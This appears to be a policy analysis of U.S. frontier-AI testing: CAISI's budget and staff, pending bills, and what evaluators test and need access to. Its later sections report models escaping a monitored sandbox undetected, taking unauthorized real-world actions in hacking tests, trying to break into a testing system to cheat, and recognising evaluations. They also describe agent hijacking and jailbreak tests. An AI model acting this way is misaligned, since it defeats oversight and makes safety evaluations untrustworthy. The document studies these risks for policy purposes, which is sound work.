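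The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. That is the amount Congress may provide, and a separate appropriations law would have to supply the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he also favoured a higher figure. Meanwhile, members added to the centre's work by adopting amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

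Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on "critical technical experts". The bill lets the secretary hire up to 15 of these experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The cap is carelessly worded. It applies to appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the secretary's general power to hire staff, so a strict reader could take 15 as the limit on staff for the whole centre. The committee evidently did not mean that, and a later draft could easily fix the wording.

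AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists no action after the committee's vote. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. If this one does, Obernolte would have to reintroduce it and the committee would have to start over. In 2024 the same committee passed a bill to authorize a similar centre, but it never became law. The U.S. Senate's *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026), a bill from February, faces the same deadline. So does a broader bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which would authorize CAISI and have outside auditors report to it, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

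If Congress passed H.R. 9363, a secretary could no longer simply close the centre, but the bill's provisions would expire five years after enactment. If the bill were signed in December 2026, they would expire in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the final year for which it authorizes money.

### Money and people

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over those three years, it went from no agreements with developers to five. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the office had about $15 million available in 2026, because it also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026, a period that ended on 30 September.

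The president requested $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, including $16 million to expand work such as rapid testing of frontier models. In November, more than a month into that fiscal year, the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. Kratsios told the July hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and Obernolte said it would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

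The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests models under voluntary arrangements, has about eight times CAISI's budget, the Associated Press reported. That implies roughly $80 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need a similar sum, $84 million, to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, and that a minimal version would need $26 million, close to the president's request. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute's share of total government spending. This comparison is less useful, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

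CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In October Reuters relayed a report that, about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the office jointly. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to them.

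Losing three people could matter a great deal at a centre as small as CAISI. NIST's public page for the centre gives no headcount, so we have to estimate its size from its budget. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other support. It adds 10 percent for further overhead, then 10 percent of that total for contractors and 8 percent for computing, which brings the cost to roughly $454,000 per employee. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 22 people.

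The same formula leaves less than $1 million a year for computing. That may be enough if developers run their models on their own servers and let the testers connect to them. It would cover little of the need if CAISI had to run large models itself, or give an AI agent days of computing time to attempt a cyberattack. NIST gives CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so CAISI probably depends on other agencies' buildings, computers and cleared staff for classified tests.

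### How many tests could it run?

The work that a testing condition would create depends on how many developers it covers, how many major models each one releases in a year, and how long an evaluation takes. None of these numbers is certain, and the following are assumptions:

- Each developer releases four major models a year.
- Each evaluation takes five people four weeks, or 20 staff-weeks. Four weeks is roughly the longest access period under Executive Order 14409.
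- An employee works 45 weeks a year.
- One employee in nine does support work. Half of the rest can test American models before release, and the others write standards, study Chinese models and help GSA.

With 22 employees, CAISI would have about 20 technical staff. If half of them were available for testing, those 10 could supply 450 staff-weeks a year. That assumption is generous, since IFP assigns only about a quarter of its proposed spending on technical and policy teams to monitoring AI and running evaluations.

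The five developers with agreements would release 20 models, and testing them would take 400 staff-weeks, which CAISI could just about manage. If the condition brought in Meta and Amazon, the total would rise to 28 models and 560 staff-weeks, more than CAISI could handle. These figures fit its known output fairly well. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations between the first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, or about 23 a year, although many may have been much lighter than the ones assumed here.

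Annual totals hide the main difficulty, which is timing. A developer that has finished a model wants to sell it, and CAISI cannot use a quiet week in March to test a model that arrives in July. The number of testers it needs is the total work divided by the weeks available:

| Workload | Staff-weeks | Weeks available | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, releases spread evenly | 400 | 45 | 9 |
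| Seven developers, releases spread evenly | 560 | 45 | 12 |
| Seven developers, six releases each | 840 | 45 | 19 |
| Four models in one month | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| Four models with two weeks' notice | 80 | 2 | 40 |

In two weeks of July 2026, CAISI issued its assessment of GLM-5.2, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and Google announced that it had given officials early access to a cyber model. With 10 testers, CAISI could properly test two models at a time. If it had four to test at once, it would have to examine each half as thoroughly or make two developers wait.

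More money would help, as the same method shows:

| Annual budget | Employees | Testers available |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (current) | 22 | 10 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | 44 | 20 |
| $27 million (president's request) | 59 | 26 |
| $84 million (IFP's full version) | 185 | 82 |

The bill's $20 million would pay for exactly enough testers to handle four models in a month, but only if the bill's new duties took up no extra staff time. No proposal smaller than IFP's full version would cover four models at two weeks' notice. Requiring four weeks' notice in the contract would be cheaper than hiring another 20 people.

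The estimate depends most on the figure of 20 staff-weeks. Software can run and mark many tests, and a small update to a model that CAISI already knows might take a few days. IFP explains that a serious evaluation takes longer because testers have to try different tools and instructions to find out what a model can do at its best, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it really solved the problem. IFP also expects that test suites will not need major updates for many years. That seems optimistic given how fast models improved in 2026, and building each new suite takes staff away from testing.

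On these assumptions, one evaluation costs about $200,000, and 28 cost less than $6 million a year. The government could find that money without a new law. IFP suggests that other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another for services. IFP considers this a stopgap, but it suits a testing condition because the department that wants a product would pay for its test. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could help fund NIST's work. Donations from the developers whose models CAISI tests would be much harder to defend.

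CAISI may find it harder to recruit staff than to get funding. Kratsios told the House committee that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". IFP budgets for a typical salary of $195,200 and expects CAISI to need special pay authority for senior researchers. Temporary staff would ease the shortage, but many would presumably come from the companies whose models they would test, or go to work for them afterwards.

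### Borrowing other testers

CAISI already gets help through the TRAINS Taskforce, which included more than ten federal agencies by May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone* (2026). The taskforce gives CAISI access to specialists it could never employ itself, such as people who know how to build a nuclear weapon. But these specialists have other jobs, and their agencies can spare them for an occasional evaluation more easily than for 28 a year, each with a deadline.

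The Energy Department's national laboratories could take on more of the work. They do classified research and have three of the world's fastest supercomputers, so they could make up for CAISI's shortage of computing power and secure buildings. The laboratories also have partnerships with leading American AI companies, according to the hearing paper. A laboratory should therefore not test a model from a company it depends on for research, or should at least disclose the relationship.

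The NSA is the obvious tester for hacking abilities, since it knows which attacks foreign governments are attempting, but it has less to offer on biology or chemistry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director helps set the classified standard and also decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, so if a testing condition relied on the NSA's designation, a developer could lose sales because of an error that neither it nor the buying agency could see.

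Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, which work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. These agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP.

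Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The existing facilities do help keep the cost down, but the staff are presumably busy with other projects, so the department would have to pay for more people or give up some of their current work. Time is a tighter constraint than money under a 30-day limit. If the NSA needed a week to review the assessor's report, the assessor would have about three weeks to test the model and write the report.

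The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would sponsor them. It also buys AI from several of the developers and has been fighting one of them, Anthropic, in court. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a centre working for the department was neutral, and a centre with a civilian sponsor would be a better choice in that case.

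Tillipman would instead have CAISI publish the common testing method and accredit qualified outside assessors, who would run the tests in secure facilities. The NSA would supply secret information about threats in a confidential annex, but would no longer control the designation. Tillipman concedes that CAISI lacks the resources and legal backing for this role today, and thinks Congress should provide them. Spreading the tests among assessors would also avoid giving one institution early access to every frontier model. Such access would make it a target for spies and for pressure from the companies.

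This would save CAISI a lot of time. If it spent four staff-weeks checking each assessor's work instead of 20 doing the test itself, four models in a month would need four CAISI reviewers. Its 10 testers could handle that and still run some evaluations of their own. CAISI should keep running some, because an office that never tests models would soon have trouble judging whether an assessor had tested one well.

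The design would take time to set up because CAISI would first have to write a method detailed enough for different assessors to get similar results, then decide which assessors were qualified and inspect their security. Giving more people access to unreleased models would also increase the risk of a leak. If developers chose and paid their own assessors, as cloud companies generally do under FedRAMP, an assessor with a reputation for finding problems might lose customers. CAISI could avoid this by assigning assessors itself and charging every developer the same fee, although it would probably need Congress's permission to collect the fee.

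## How would mandatory testing by statute differ?

Congress could require every developer that trains a large enough model to have it tested, even if the developer sells nothing to the government. Two senators proposed this in September 2025. A bipartisan group in the House has since proposed a law that relies on outside audits, published reports and incident reporting, with no compulsory government testing.

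### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" and would require developers of advanced systems to take part.

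A system counts as advanced if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for interstate or foreign commerce. The duty begins when a company takes steps to start the training run. The bill sets no minimum for revenue or spending, so it would cover a startup that downloaded a very large open model and substantially modified it, even though the startup could not hand over the original training data. Foreign developers are not exempt, but collecting a fine from a company in Beijing would be difficult.

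The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That protects developers from a sudden expansion of the law. It also makes the threshold hard to lower if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

On request, a developer would have to supply whatever the programme needs. The bill gives these examples:

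- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy
- the interface or other software through which people use it
- detailed information about its training and design

The department would use this material to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming" (deceiving the people who design or operate the system). It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Testers would have to try jailbreaks at least as strong as those they expect in the real world, using attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks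 the testers found.

Congress would get a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and an update at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months to test models and write the first plan. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

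### One release under the bill

Suppose the programme is running and a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, having used 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer plans to release the model to a few business partners on 15 April and to the public on 1 May.

The developer became subject to the law months earlier, when it prepared to start the training run. In March the department asks for the weights, code and training data, and the developer supplies them. The developer's own engineers can already use the model, because the bill defines deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". The partners are outside the developer's custody, so it must comply by 15 April, two weeks before the public launch.

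In early April the testers report that they jailbroke the model and got useful help with attacking a power grid. They recommend stronger safeguards, but the developer disagrees and releases the model on schedule. The Senate bill allows this. It bars deployment "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires only that the developer participate and provide the requested materials.

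A developer that refused to hand over its training data would be in a much worse position. It would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A refusal lasting from 1 April through 31 May would bring a fine of at least $61 million. The developer would also violate the deployment bar from 15 April, but the bill is unclear about whether that would double the daily minimum.

It is also unclear what would happen if the testers were still working on 15 April. The developer could argue that it was free to release the model because it had answered every request. The department could reply that participating means waiting for the tests to finish. The bill sets no deadline for testing and gives the department no explicit power to make rules on the question, so a court might have to decide whether the law lets officials delay a release indefinitely.

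### Support and objections

Hawley and Blumenthal say they want to give Congress test data on which to base regulation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts their mandatory scheme with the existing patchwork of voluntary commitments. The main advantage of a mandate is that a developer could not withdraw from testing when it had a worrying model or a tight launch schedule. The department could also demand models used only internally, which most contract conditions would not cover.

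Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) doubts that the programme would remain a way of gathering evidence. It concedes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but calls compulsory disclosure combined with fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The required recommendations on licensing make that plausible, but it is far from certain because Congress would have to pass another law before the department could refuse permission to release a model.

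Choosing the Energy Department has advantages, because its national laboratories already have the computers, secure buildings and specialists that CAISI lacks. But the bill does not mention CAISI, so developers that already work with it could have to submit the same model to two federal testers at about the same time. The department could avoid this by having CAISI run the unclassified tests, although the bill would not require it to.

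The department's power to demand material and test for risks is also too broad. A request for weights is easier to justify than one for all of a developer's training data, since testers can measure most dangerous abilities without that data. The list of risks includes some that a laboratory cannot test well, such as a model's effect on the labour market. That depends on who buys the model and what they do with it, which testers could only guess at before release. The definition of "loss of control" covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which includes many ordinary chatbot errors. Because a bad result would not block a release, the loose definitions would mostly waste testers' time. They would do more harm if Congress later turned the same list into a licensing standard.

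Developers would probably object most to the treatment of trade secrets. The bill has no rule on how the department must store a developer's weights, who may see them, or whether the public could request the records. It provides for classified testing, which would protect some results, but a developer would have to rely on general law for the rest. The lack of storage and access rules is a serious omission because foreign spies would want to steal a collection of several companies' best models.

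Chemical Facility Security News points out that the bill also provides no new money. The department could probably afford the evaluations, but it would also have to pay to guard the weights and training data and to study a much wider set of risks than CAISI does.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Like the bill to codify CAISI, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

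### The House alternative

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI would also receive their reports and refer possible violations to the Attorney General.

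CAISI would also evaluate models, but only with public information or what developers chose to provide. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years, ten times CAISI's recent budget, and let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers. The draft would exempt information that companies gave CAISI from public records requests. The sections on CAISI and on transparency would expire after three years.

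Much of the opposition was to a different part of the draft, which would override state AI laws for three years. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

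On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the Senate bill, but counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer's duties increase with its size:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
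|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, usually every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed assessor, which reports to the government at least every six months |

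The annual auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own plan, so a weak plan would pass if the developer followed it. The licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's plan and safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The developer then has 14 days to tell the assessor how it will respond to any recommended corrections.

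The FRONTIER Act does not require government employees to test models at any stage, and it does not mention CAISI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license assessors and receive reports. That official could presumably ask CAISI for help, since both would be in the Commerce Department. The separate bill to codify CAISI would keep its testing voluntary.

Unlike the Senate bill, the act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's release, its development or even the developer's own use of it if the secretary found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. An assessor that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. In the power-grid example, the Senate bill would give officials better information about the model, because their own testers would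 have examined it, but only the FRONTIER Act would let them stop the release.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to a contract condition

The FRONTIER Act would also make the emergency power the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict or condition a model's deployment because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The act expressly protects states' power to set rules for their own AI purchases but has no similar protection for federal purchasing.

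A contract condition that required only access would probably survive, because it would apply to every model and would not depend on finding a danger. A pass-fail condition would be easier to challenge. If an agency refused to buy a model because CAISI thought it could cause a catastrophe, the developer could argue that the agency had restricted the model's deployment outside the emergency process. As with the bill to codify CAISI, Congress could prevent the dispute by exempting federal purchasing.

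### Speed, durability and reach

Contracts are the faster route. GSA's AI clause took about seven months from first draft to effective date, while the Senate bill has spent more than 14 months in committee. The FRONTIER Act would also take effect slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. Even if that licence were issued on the same day as the rules, the hiring deadline could fall about a year and a half after enactment.

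The House bill has more support than the Senate bill but had advanced little by the autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows its referral to two committees on 23 July and nothing later. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 other AI bills or packages approved in committee had reached the House floor by 17 September.

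The FRONTIER Act faces the same January deadline. The next Congress may be more willing to regulate, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation. A contract condition would need the same president's support, or a law requiring agencies to adopt it. For the next two years, White House opposition could block either route unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override a veto.

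A statute would survive a change of president better than an executive order on contracts, but a hostile administration could still understaff the testing programme or decline to pursue fines.

The penalties also differ in size. A year of fines at the Senate bill's minimum would total $365 million, nearly twice the $191 million a year that OpenAI might earn from a million government users at its old list price. But $365 million is 3.65 percent of OpenAI's mid-2025 annualized revenue, so a rich developer might pay the minimum to protect a valuable secret unless courts imposed much larger fines.

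Mandatory testing by statute would differ most clearly for a company that sells nothing and uses a very powerful model only for its own research. A contract condition would not affect that company, but the Senate bill would require it to let the government test the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report serious incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would avoid the audits because it has no revenue, however much it spent on training.

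| | Contract condition | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that sell to agencies, directly or through other companies | Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a model above 10²⁶ operations | Developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies |
| Legal force | A term of sale, which a developer can refuse and still release its model | A legal duty to take part in testing, with no deployment otherwise | A legal duty to report and, for larger companies, undergo audits; emergency orders can stop a release |
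| Penalty | Lost contracts, and possible lawsuits over false certification | At least $1 million a day | Generally up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for violating an emergency order |
| Speed of adoption | Months | Needs an act of Congress, then 90 days to set up the programme | Needs an act of Congress, then a year or more for the main duties |
| Durability | A later president can revoke it | Seven years unless Congress renews it | No expiry date |
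| Firms that do not sell to the government | No direct effect, though customers may press them to accept testing | Same duties as federal suppliers | Same duties as federal suppliers of the same size |

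## What would be tested, and what access would testers need?

A testing condition could cover how much a model could help an attacker, whether a product is secure when an agency uses it, and how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. Which of these it covers determines how much of a developer's most valuable property testers would need to see.

### Dangerous capabilities, product security and conduct

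Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. For hacking, the British and American institutes use The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST reported in July 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-guarded agency. For chemistry, CAISI can use DualChem. For biology, testers could ask novices to plan a laboratory procedure, some with the model and some with only the internet, and compare their plans.

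Product security tests check whether outsiders or careless users could cause the product to harm the agency. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email telling it to forward the user's files. HijackEval, a private CAISI test, runs the model in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain attacks. An agency worried about leaks could add a fake personnel file and check whether an outside email can get the agent to send it. To measure resistance to misuse, CAISI gives the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, then repeats them with published jailbreaks.

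Conduct means what a model does when its instructions do not call for harm. UK AISI, the British AI Security Institute, has tested whether early versions of two Anthropic models would sabotage AI safety research they were supposed to help with. Conduct also includes bias and inaccuracy. NIST reported that CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek checked whether the Chinese company's models repeated misleading political narratives. Conduct is harder to test than capability because, as UK AISI explains, testers must find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, not just whether it can.

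Existing arrangements cover these subjects unevenly:

| Arrangement | Dangerous capabilities | Product security | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Yes | Partly; OpenAI's work includes attacks on its agents | Not in the public descriptions |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking only | No | No |
| CAISI's memorandum with GSA | No | Yes | No public commitment |
| GSA's AI clause | Only if an agency chooses to add them | Safety | Bias and truthfulness |
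| White House accord | The company monitors them | An outside auditor checks the company's controls | The company monitors whether models behave as intended |

If a contract required only "CAISI testing", the agency might not learn whether an AI agent stays within its permissions, so the contract would have to specify what CAISI should test.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI combined different kinds of test in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI scores the attack against 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

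CAISI also ran tests of general ability. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | Public | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

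GPT-5.5 leads one hacking test and Mythos Preview leads the other, so a ranking based on a single test could be wrong. CAISI also combines results into a scale where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solved half the tasks would solve about 91 percent after gaining 400 points.

CAISI tried 31 published hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American ones. An agency that tested only with published attacks would have missed this difference.

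The misuse results depended heavily on wording. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which call for working attacks without stating a criminal purpose.

### What DualChem adds

Scale AI and CAISI built DualChem, a 600-question test, around requests that are ambiguous in this way. The best models scored about 67 percent. Scale told FedScoop that CAISI chose chemistry as the subject.

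Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often than low-risk, high-benefit ones, but the results showed no such pattern. The models often answered even when they had flagged a question as dual-use, which is a poor result for their safeguards but makes the accuracy scores easier to interpret. A model that refused every question would score zero even if it knew all the answers. Because these models answered often, refusals probably hid little of what they knew.

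CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that testers measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives, specify the attacker, the tools that person already has and the obstacle the model removes. They should then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability or required expertise. A correct answer about synthesis adds little danger if the attacker could find it in a textbook, or if the real obstacle is buying the ingredients.

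### What each level of access can reveal

Many tests need only the interface that ordinary customers use, including tests for hijacking, leaks, bias and weak safeguards in the product as sold. The developer risks very little, but the testers risk exposing their questions, because each one passes through the developer's servers. That would be unacceptable for a question based on secret intelligence, unless the model ran in a classified environment. CAISI is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

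To measure dangerous capabilities, testers need a version of the model that refuses less. Refusals come from both the model's training and separate filters around it, so removing one source leaves the other. For its GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested American models with the filters off but their trained refusals intact.

Those remaining refusals can hide much of what a model can do. UK AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. It asked the model to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched its actions. The model refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, it escaped undetected 45 percent of the time, or in about 16 percent of all runs. A tester who saw only the 16 percent figure would underestimate what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

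Such versions are also more dangerous to handle. In a UK AISI hacking test with safeguards off and internet access allowed, an earlier model, Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported the incident on 4 August, paused its riskiest hacking tests, and resumed most testing around 1 October. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls and live monitoring. CAISI would need similar protections before it made such tests routine. A two-month pause at CAISI would delay every developer that needed a test to sell to the government, unless its contract accepted an offer of access in place of a completed test.

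Reasoning text, which a model writes as it works toward an answer, can help testers understand why the model did something. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. Its actions alone would not have revealed this. Developers have a commercial reason to guard reasoning text because rivals could train models on it, but a leak of the text would do far less damage than a leak of the model itself.

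The text is becoming less informative, however. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing any working. The previous best among the models UK AISI had tested was about six minutes. A model that can solve harder problems without written working can leave more of its reasoning out of the text testers read.

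Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the testers choose. It can show how easily someone could remove refusals or bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so the misuse results are only a lower bound on what a determined user could get. Such testing matters most for a model whose files the developer plans to publish. For a closed model, the developer could do the extra training on its own servers and delete the result, so CAISI would not have to guard a more dangerous version.

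With the model's weights, testers could run their own copy and examine its internal calculations. CAISI already runs its own copies of Chinese open models. It tested GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled, but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Examining the internal calculations could reveal suspicions that don't appear in anything the model writes. But a thief who copied the weights could run the model indefinitely without the developer's filters. Testers could instead use their own tools on the developer's servers, which would provide much of the benefit without creating another copy to steal.

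The developer's own test records can reveal rare behaviour that a four-week evaluation would almost certainly miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic discovered a fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the outside request led to a discovery before METR had read anything. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

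Test records contain trade secrets and perhaps personal data, but they cannot be used to run a model. Their main weakness is that the developer decides what to keep and share. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but a contract should still require a sample of raw transcripts as well as the developer's summary.

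### What the tests can miss

Testers can underestimate a model by using it badly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without its developer's recommended prompt. GLM-5.2 also scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint British and American assessment, against 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. This small difference may come from the setup, but it would matter if the government set a threshold at 23 percent. Getting the best performance from a model takes time and usually advice from its developer, which is one reason to want the developer's cooperation.

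Contamination causes the opposite error. If a test's questions or answers appeared in a model's training data, the model's score partly measures memory and can overstate its ability. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 36 on the private PortBench. In NIST's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test and 34 on the private one. Contamination is a likely cause of the wider gaps on the private test, though the two tests also involve different kinds of programming. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has started a platform that grades models on data nobody else has. A testing condition would make it more expensive to keep questions fresh, because CAISI would test the same companies' models several times a year.

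Models also cheat on tests, and UK AISI treats the cheating rates it detects as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts. A setup error had made one hacking test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. The attempt failed, but a model that stole the answers could look more capable than it was.

The hardest problem is that a model may suspect it is being tested and behave differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, presents new evidence. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

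The 96 percent figure is the share of runs in one test in which the model considered that it might be in a test. It does not show how often the model concluded that it was, how often it changed its behaviour, or how often it considers the same possibility in ordinary use. A comparison with ordinary use would be useful, because a model that considered the possibility just as often there could not reliably limit its good behaviour to tests.

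Anthropic's own figure for the same model comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. The company's investigators used tools that read the model's internal state, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a meaningful choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

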